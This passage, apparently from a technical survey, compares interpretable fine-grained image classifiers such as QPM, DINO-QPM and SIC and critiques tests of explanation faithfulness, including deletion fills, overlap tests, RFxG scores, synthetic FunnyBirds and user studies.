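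CHiQPM lists two further obstacles among its limitations. Some features may capture a real pattern that people have no word for, such as a particular texture on the necks of black birds, and no established method distinguishes these from features with mixed meanings. The heatmaps for individual features also seem unreliable on ImageNet, where each feature serves about 100 classes. Much of one feature's response consistently fell on the same patch of the image, whatever the image showed.

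### Using a network that already exists

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, and some of the best features now come from large networks trained on images without labels. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves one such network, DINOv2, unchanged and trains only a small network on top of it. DINOv2 divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each. The small network converts each patch vector into new features and averages them over the image. The three stages of QPM then proceed as before. A further loss term penalises the total response of the feature maps, which removes scattered responses in the background.

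The table compares the models on uncropped CUB images and on Stanford Cars. The last column shows the share of the heatmap that falls inside a slightly enlarged outline of the bird. All values are percentages.

| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | Heat inside the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 87.9 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| QPM on ResNet50 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

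Here the readable model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one. A version with only 40 features in total and four per class did equally well. However, Zimmermann and colleagues note that their linear layer performs worse than the one in the original DINOv2 work, which also used information from several layers. The 0.4-point lead on CUB therefore doesn't show that DINO-QPM beats the best ordinary classifier on these features.

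In one DINO-QPM, Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four features, and the one feature that belongs only to Brewer's Blackbird responds at the beak. Bird guides also use the beak to separate the two. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but the model might be responding to something else about the bird.

A bright patch is weak evidence about this because DINOv2 mixes information between patches before the small network processes them. The vector for the beak patch can contain information about the tail or the background. DINO-QPM seems to benefit from the mixing. When a larger version of DINOv2 gave lower accuracy, Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that its patch vectors contained too little information about the whole image.

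They aptly call the last column of the table "Plausibility". One variant of their model classified from DINOv2's single summary vector and produced its maps separately from the patches, so the maps had no direct connection to the features that decided the class. Even so, 99.2% of the heat fell inside the bird. The researchers themselves consider the high score less meaningful here. So a classifier's heatmap can fall almost entirely on the bird without locating the evidence the classifier used.

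### Classes made of training images

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, try to make the path from pixels to score exact as well. SIC doesn't assign named or nameable features to a class. It represents each class by several vectors that come from real training images, and it scores a new image by adding up its similarities to them:

$$y_c = b + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \mathrm{sim}(f, v_{c,i}), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(f,v) = \lVert f\rVert\,\cos(f,v)^B$$

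The vectors $v_{c,i}$ are the class's representatives, $b$ is the same for every class, and $\tau$ is a constant that keeps the scores in a useful range. All the vectors are non-negative, and a larger exponent $B$ makes the score depend more on the angle between them.

SIC chooses representatives for each class by clustering the feature vectors of its training images and taking the image nearest to each cluster's centre. Each representative is therefore a picture that the user can look at, unlike an average. Comparing the representatives of different classes gives a similarity matrix based on the same kind of comparison that the classifier uses.

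The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no offsets or ordinary nonlinear units. For an image $x$, the whole network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a matrix that depends on the image, $W(x)\,x$. SIC can therefore divide a class's score among the pixels exactly, apart from the constant $b$. It can divide the margin between two classes in the same way, by subtracting one class's pixel contributions from the other's.

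SIC also gives a single class's score a fixed meaning. Wolf and colleagues train it to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so adding 100 to every logit would change those decisions but would leave softmax probabilities unchanged.

Wolf and colleagues report that SIC's accuracy is competitive with that of ordinary and interpretable networks on three tasks, including dog breed recognition. They define an explanation as faithful if it satisfies six mathematical axioms, and prove that SIC's explanations do. One axiom requires the contributions to add up to the score, and another requires that an input with no effect has zero contribution.

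These guarantees are useful, but even when an explanation satisfies all six axioms, a pixel's contribution can differ from how much the output would change without that pixel. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4) has an output of 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If the first input becomes 0, the output falls to 2.56, a drop of 2.44 rather than 1.8, because the matrix changes along with the input.

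A user comparing two breeds has to do more work with SIC than with QPM. SIC highlights regions in the new photograph and in the representatives of each class, and the user has to work out what those regions have in common. The standard pictures also show only positive contributions, so regions that two breeds share tend to be highlighted for both. SIC's scores can be contrasted exactly, but the display doesn't do this automatically.

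### A different classifier from the one in use

None of these models explains an existing classifier. QPM starts from a trained network, but retraining changes its features. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.855 between each selected feature before and after retraining in QPM, and 0.776 in CHiQPM. The final layer changes even more, from 2,048 weights per class to a list of five features.

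Models with similar accuracy can still classify images differently. QPM and the plain ResNet50 would disagree on 28.3% of the cropped bird photographs if they never both misclassified the same one. The real figure is probably much lower, but the paper doesn't report it.

A test with altered backgrounds shows how much QPM can differ from the plain ResNet50. In the TravelingBirds dataset, every training image of a species has the same kind of scene behind the bird, while the test images have scenes picked at random. Without cropping, the plain ResNet50 scored 33.8% and QPM 64.7%, although they were only 1.3 points apart on ordinary photographs. Norrenbrock and colleagues raised QPM's score to 68.9% by changing $\ell_k$ to favour features near the centre of the image, where the bird usually is. An explanation of this QPM that pointed to the bird would misrepresent the plain network, which evidently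 depended much more on the scene.

This is a good reason to use QPM if the choice of classifier is still open. Building a CHiQPM on the researchers' hardware takes about eight hours for CUB, including training the first network, and 116 hours for ImageNet. DINO-QPM needs about 6 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 40 for QPM on ResNet50. But explaining a decision that another classifier has already made still requires a post-hoc method.

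## How well do the tests of faithfulness work?

A post-hoc explanation may not describe the classifier accurately, so researchers have to test it. Most use deletion tests, which supply part of the evidence for PCX, Finer-CAM, CASE and CCI. But a deletion test measures how a classifier responds to a damaged input, which can differ from how it used the original.

### Deleting means replacing

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a deletion test has to put something in place of the pixels it removes. Common fills are black, an average colour and a blurred copy of the picture. The toy classifier shows why the choice matters, if we delete features instead of pixels. Replacing the value $f_k$ of feature $k$ with a fill $r_k$ lowers the logit of class $c$ by

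$$w_{c,k}\,(f_k - r_k)$$

The usual photograph has features (4, 1, 0.5, 0). With a fill of zero, deleting the blue body lowers A's logit by 12, and deleting the wing bar lowers it by 2. If the fill is instead the average of a typical A and a typical B, which is (4, 0.5, 0.5, 0), deleting the blue body doesn't change the logit, and deleting the wing bar lowers it by 1. An explanation that ranks the blue body first therefore passes the test only when the fill is zero.

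Filling with zero therefore implicitly compares the photograph with a bird that has no traits, while filling with the average compares it with an ordinary blue bird. The average can also show that the absence of a trait matters. A typical B has no wing bar, and replacing that 0 with the average of 0.5 raises A's logit by 1 point, whereas filling with zero leaves it unchanged.

Painting over part of an image may hide much less than it seems to. Black paint hardly changes a black cowbird's wing, but it greatly changes a yellow siskin's. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of an image. Painting each segment in its own average colour hid less from the model than painting every segment in one colour, and the difference grew as the segments got smaller. A patch of blue wing painted in its own average colour is still blue, so the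 test would miss a classifier's reliance on plumage colour and mostly detect its reliance on texture.

Masked images also look unlike the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared masks based on explanations with random masks, and concluded that the score falls both because the image loses information and because isolated pixels make it look strange. A method whose brightest pixels are scattered breaks up more of the picture than Grad-CAM, whose brightest pixels form a blob or two, so it could cause a larger drop in the score without finding better evidence. Retraining the classifier on masked images would make them resemble its training data, but the test would then evaluate a different classifier.

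Test results also depend on how much of the image is removed. In experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that deleting the pixels chosen by integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but the decline later stalled. Integrated gradients would therefore do better in a test that stops early than in one that follows the whole curve.

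For fine-grained classes, even a small share of the pixels can be too large for a useful test. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, 5% of the pixels would fill a square about 50 pixels across, which could cover a small bird's whole head. A test at 5% may therefore not distinguish a heatmap that marks the eye from one that marks the head.

### How much do the rankings change?

Deletion tests remove the pixels that an attribution method marks as important, and insertion tests add them back. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that in both tests, the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to the values used to fill in missing pixels. Other recent results suggest that the effect is largest when the methods' scores are close.

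*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that, on breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods on deletion with every fill, but their order depended on the fill. The study then used attention masking, which makes a vision transformer ignore the removed patches instead of recolouring them. Even then, Grad-CAM scored best over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout scored best on a variant called Deletion30.

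Large differences seem to remain when the fill changes. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment from "Why Not Other Classes?" on CUB and also tried filling with zeros and with the average colour. The table shows the second-ranked class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability, which started at 28.8%.

| Fill | Keeping Grad-CAM's regions (%) | Keeping contrastive regions (%) |
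|---|---|---|
| Blur | 46.1 | 75.9 |
| Zeros | 46.9 | 76.1 |
| Average colour | 46.8 | 75.9 |

The 30-point gap between the methods is far larger than the effect of the fill. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also reports the same trends with black pixels, blur, noise and other fills. But Finer-CAM improved on Grad-CAM by only about a tenth on most datasets, so its lead is worth checking with several fills.

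Current papers deal with the problem in different ways. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one fill but hides cases where the scores differ between fills, so it would be better to report the separate scores too. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image, and replaces them with an average colour. If the explanation is good, the target's probability should stay high for as long as possible. The paper's second test fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to avoid obvious patches.

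Deleting the highlighted pixels last tests whether they are enough for the prediction, while the ordinary test of deleting them first shows whether the classifier needs them. The two tests can give different results. If either the crest or the beak is enough to identify a bird, deleting only the crest changes the prediction little, even though the crest alone would support it.

### Tests that restate the method's aim

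Finer-CAM explains the target class's logit minus a fraction of a rival class's logit. Its main score, the relative drop, measures how much masking reduces the target's lead over a rival. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second-ranked class as the rival directly optimises this score.

With a linear final layer, we can work out how strong this advantage is. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount that cell $i$ of the feature maps adds to the margin. Setting the features in a set $S$ of cells to zero lowers the margin by

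$$\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i$$

The full-margin map ranks the cells with the largest $\delta_i$ first, and deleting those cells gives the largest possible drop in the margin for a fixed number of cells. If the test deleted feature cells and measured that drop, the map could never score worse than Grad-CAM, whatever the photographs showed.

The actual experiment masked pixels and measured probabilities, so a positive result wasn't guaranteed. A cell in a late layer draws on a large part of the picture, and the image encoder that Zhang and colleagues used mixes information between distant patches, so the pixels under a bright cell may not be the ones that produced its value. The higher relative drop shows that the highlighted pixels influence the choice between the two classes, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM describes its own target, the single logit, any less accurately.

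A more independent test would fix the rival in advance, for instance from a similarity matrix, so that the score doesn't favour one choice of rival. It would include a comparison with a method that also uses the rival, such as covering each patch in turn and recording the target's lead over the rival. It would also delete the evidence for the rival, which should widen that lead.

Most importantly, the test should change the image in a way that the method doesn't already assume. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts, so a researcher could replace the eye of a Bronzed Cowbird with the eye of a Shiny Cowbird. If the explanation correctly identifies the eye as the deciding feature, this swap should reduce the margin sharply, and swapping the feet should reduce it much less. The edited pictures would still show complete birds, although visible seams could affect the classifier.

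### Do two classes get different heatmaps?

Williamson and colleagues propose a test of class sensitivity that doesn't delete anything. They produce one heatmap for the class the network ranks first and another for the class it ranks second, then measure how much the brightest 5% of pixels in each overlap. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%.

One test compared CASE with five methods related to Grad-CAM on four networks, using images that each network classified correctly. It masked the 5% of pixels that each method highlighted most strongly and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table gives the ImageNet results, with drops in percentage points.

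| Method | Networks on which it passed | Drop, ConvNeXt | Drop, DenseNet | Drop, ResNet | Drop, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | All four | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, VGG | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Score-CAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, ResNet | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Ablation-CAM | DenseNet | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
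| Layer-CAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |

CASE was the only method to pass on all four networks. The experiments also used CIFAR-100, but the detailed results for that dataset cover only DenseNet, where all six methods passed in each of five training runs.

CASE's confidence drops were about average among the methods tested. They were significantly larger than those of Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM on ConvNeXt, and didn't differ significantly from any other method's on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM produced significantly larger drops than CASE. Williamson and colleagues say that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the drop they report for it is well below CASE's. The drops varied widely between images, with standard deviations often nearly twice the mean, which suggests that a minority of images account for much of the effect.

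Williamson and colleagues explain the VGG result by saying that the regions that distinguish two classes aren't always the ones that most affect confidence. This is plausible, but if a large drop in confidence counts in CASE's favour and a small one only shows that CASE highlights something else, the test can't count against the method. Measuring the drop in the margin between the two classes would suit CASE's purpose better.

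### Why low overlap is not faithfulness

A classifier may use the same part of a bird to recognise two classes. Suppose it recognises one gull by a yellow eye and another by a dark eye, and is given a photograph in which the eye's colour is unclear. A faithful heatmap for either gull's logit would highlight the eye, so the overlap would be close to 100% and the method would fail the test.

The test can just as easily make the opposite error and pass heatmaps that explain nothing. Two heatmaps of random noise would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels and pass comfortably. Any test of this kind therefore needs a second test to show that the highlighted regions matter to the classifier.

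The toy photograph gives a less extreme case. For A, with B as the contrast class, CASE's brightest cell is the wing. For B, with A as the contrast class, the brightest cells are the head and breast, which score 4.6 each, while the tail scores 3.8. The brightest cells for A and B don't overlap, so CASE passes. But the correct cell for B is the tail, because the head and breast add nothing to the margin between the two species.

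DenseNet's results may be a real example. Williamson and colleagues took its heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, where every method passed. They suggest that this layer's few active feature maps are highly specific to each class. However, each layer in a DenseNet appends its output to the outputs of earlier layers, and this one supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the classifier uses. The heatmaps therefore leave out nearly all the evidence. When they used a later layer that includes all the maps, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed.

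The test's design also favours contrastive methods. A map of the full margin for A over B is the exact negative of the map for B over A, so their positive regions can't overlap. CASE isn't an exact margin, but the classes it subtracts will often include the second-ranked one. Contrastive maps therefore have low overlap almost by construction, whereas maps that explain one logit at a time can legitimately overlap a lot.

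Passing the test also doesn't show how different two maps are. With enough images, median overlaps of 5% and 45% would both pass. The overlap also rises as the test includes more pixels, as Williamson and colleagues found when they increased the share from 5% to 10% and 15%. Reporting each method's median overlap next to the overlap expected by chance would be more informative.

### Repeating "Why Not Other Classes?"

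Eriksson and colleagues wrote their own code to repeat the main experiments from Wang and Wang's "Why Not Other Classes?", which proposed explaining the probability instead of the logit. They reproduced the blurring results and also an experiment, run on nine networks, that changed each image slightly in the direction given by an explanation. Changes based on the contrastive explanation raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while changes based on the ordinary one raised the target's logit.

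Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary explanations have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in the repeated experiment, the negative areas of the Grad-CAM maps were much larger in every example shown. They suspect that the original paper drew its maps differently, but it doesn't describe the procedure in enough detail to check. This matters because users see the colours and not the numbers behind them.

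The original paper also gave the wrong formula for changing the images and stated a limit on the changes that was a third of the one used, which Eriksson and colleagues learned only by writing to the authors. It didn't mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the features. These problems didn't overturn the main result, but they made it much harder to check independently.

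Eriksson and colleagues call the positive results "very expected", because the contrastive method follows the gradient of the same probability that the experiments measure. They consider the clearer heatmaps to be the paper's main contribution. "Very expected" is a fair description of the results of the experiment with small changes, which does little more than confirm that a small step along a probability's gradient raises that probability. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence, because blurring whole regions changes the image much more than the small changes whose effects a gradient describes.

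They also tested the images that the original experiment had left out, in which the second-ranked class had a probability below 10%. On these images, the difference largely disappeared. The first-ranked class began with an average probability of 98.5%. Keeping only its positive regions left that probability at 98.1% with Grad-CAM and 97.9% with the contrastive version.

This comparison can hardly show an improvement, because a probability of 98.5% has little room to rise. Keeping only the negative regions was more informative. It lowered the probability to 44% with Grad-CAM and 35% with the contrastive version, so the contrastive map identified the evidence against the target somewhat better.

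The contrast weakens when no rival is much more probable than the others, because the method then subtracts an average of many classes, which removes little of what the target shares with any one of them. High confidence in the target doesn't cause this. A rival with a probability of only 0.1% still accounts for nearly all of what is subtracted if the other rivals are far less probable. A user who wants to compare two particular species can avoid the problem by naming one as the foil and explaining the margin between their scores.

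### Different scores for different questions

Elisha and colleagues argue that the score used to test an explanation should fit the question the explanation answers. Their framework, RFxG, separates questions about one target from questions that contrast it with another, and questions about single classes from questions about groups, such as all cars. It computes each of its four scores by masking the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image.

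- CCS is for one class against another, such as a sports car against a convertible.
- CGC is for one class against the rest of its group.
- PGS is for a whole group, such as cars.
- CGS is for one group against another, such as cars against trucks.

CCS is the most relevant to similar species. Let $A$ be the top class and $B$ the highest-scoring other class in its group. The test deletes the pixels that favour $B$ over $A$ and averages $A$'s remaining lead:

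$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image after masking a share $\alpha$ of the pixels, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve.

The formula doesn't subtract $A$'s starting lead. In the toy photograph, $A$ leads $B$ by 0.64 in probability. Deleting the tail, which is the correct region, raises the lead to 0.76, while deleting something irrelevant leaves it at 0.64. Most of the score therefore comes from the starting lead. A map that ranks the background first for deletion and the bird last could also score well without comparing the classes. Subtracting the starting lead, and adding a random map and a simple outline of the object as baselines, would make the score easier to interpret.

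Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and network type on ImageNet and two other general image collections. The table shows the ImageNet results for ResNet50. CDROP is the older contrastive score that Xie and colleagues used for CWOX. Higher values are better throughout.

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 | 7.85 |
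| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 5.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 7.54 |

IIA, which accumulates gradients over several layers, came first on all four new scores. Three of the framework's developers had also helped to develop IIA. On CDROP it came third, which Elisha and colleagues interpret as a sign that CDROP is faulty. But a method's failure to win is weak evidence against a score, especially when the people judging the score helped to develop the method. They also have separate objections to CDROP, including the way it handles maps with few blank areas.

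The four new scores rank the five methods in the same order, although each is meant to answer a different question. They may all be measuring the same ability, such as how precisely a method finds the object. Elisha and colleagues produced contrastive maps by adapting most of the methods to explain the difference between two classes' scores, so CCS, like the relative drop, partly measures what the adapted methods were designed to do.

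They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC. But these scores can't be compared this way, since each measures a different quantity. PGS also can't be a percentage if its value is 46. It averages the drop in probability over a group of at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average drop can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. The conclusion may still be true, since a classifier's evidence for "dog" is plausibly easier to locate than its evidence for one breed.

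### Tests with a known answer

Some tests avoid these problems by using images for which the correct explanation is known in advance. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, is a dataset of synthetic birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Because a program draws the birds, it can redraw the same scene without the beak, leaving no black patch. The resulting change in the classifier's output shows how much the beak mattered, and a faithful heatmap should give the beak similar importance.

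Synthetic birds are well suited to testing contrastive explanations. Suppose two species differ only in the beak, and every other part, pose and background appears equally often with both. A classifier that reliably separates them in new images must be using the beak, so a contrastive heatmap that highlights the wing is misleading, even if it looks plausible.

Tests on synthetic birds with known differences still have limits. If two species differ in both beak and tail, the classifier may use either one, and redrawing the bird is the only way to tell which. A bird without a beak may also be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so the training images should include birds with missing parts. A method that works on simple synthetic parts may still fail on two real tern species, whose differences are smaller and vary with age and season.

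Researchers can create a test with a known answer from real photographs by adding a clue to them, as in TravelingBirds. The plain ResNet50 relied heavily on the backgrounds in those photographs, so a faithful heatmap for it should often highlight the background. A method that always highlights the bird should fail the test.

### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Another approach is to test whether people can use visual explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, as in HIVE, a framework that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to Williamson and colleagues, tests with HIVE showed that explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong, and that methods often produce indistinguishable explanations for right and wrong predictions.

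Later work hasn't removed this concern. Schlinge and colleagues cite confirmation bias and subjective interpretation as reasons users of part-prototype networks struggle to guess the prediction correctly, and conclude that these networks aren't yet reliable enough to support human decisions. Xie and colleagues' matching task doesn't remove the concern either, because people can match a heatmap to a label without being able to judge whether the label is right.

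User studies measure usefulness, not faithfulness. A faithful heatmap may highlight the wing of a misclassified finch, but users will notice the error only if they know what that finch's wing should look like. An unfaithful map could also help. If its colours faded whenever the classifier was uncertain, people would learn to distrust predictions with faint maps, even though the maps wouldn't show which features the classifier used. A good study would therefore include a group that sees only the classifier's confidence.

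### Tests for prototypes and concepts

Nearly all these tests were designed for heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues explicitly exclude concept-based methods, and Williamson and colleagues compare only methods related to Grad-CAM. Schlinge and colleagues test the part prototypes of ProtoPNet and two related networks on CUB, but not class prototypes. One of their tests adds noise outside the region that a prototype highlights and checks whether the prototype's similarity score stays the same. Another measures whether different prototypes respond at different places. It is open to the same objection as CASE's overlap test, because two prototypes could respond at the same place and still represent different things, such as the colour of an eye and its shape.

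The main evidence for the faithfulness of class prototypes is PCX's deletion test, which measures the target class's logit, so a poor comparison between classes can still score well. Suppose, in a toy example, that images of species A are bluer than images of species B. Subtracting the prototypes then wrongly ranks the blue body first. Deleting the blue body lowers A's logit sharply, which looks like excellent support for the ranking. Only measuring the margin between A's and B's logits would reveal the mistake.

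The evidence for CCI is better on this point because its test on 202 pairs of classes measured the margin and included a random ranking. But the test still relied on deletion, and the concepts came from the same approximation of the network's features. Neither class prototypes nor concept contrasts appear to have been tested with synthetic birds or in a user study like HIVE.

Researchers could use QPM to build a concept test with a known answer. When two of its classes share four of their five features, the margin between them is exactly one feature minus another. A researcher could hide the feature lists, apply a concept method to the network, and check whether it finds those two features and gives them the correct signs. This would test the method's account of the network's last step on real photographs, without filling in any pixels, but it wouldn't test the names people give the features.
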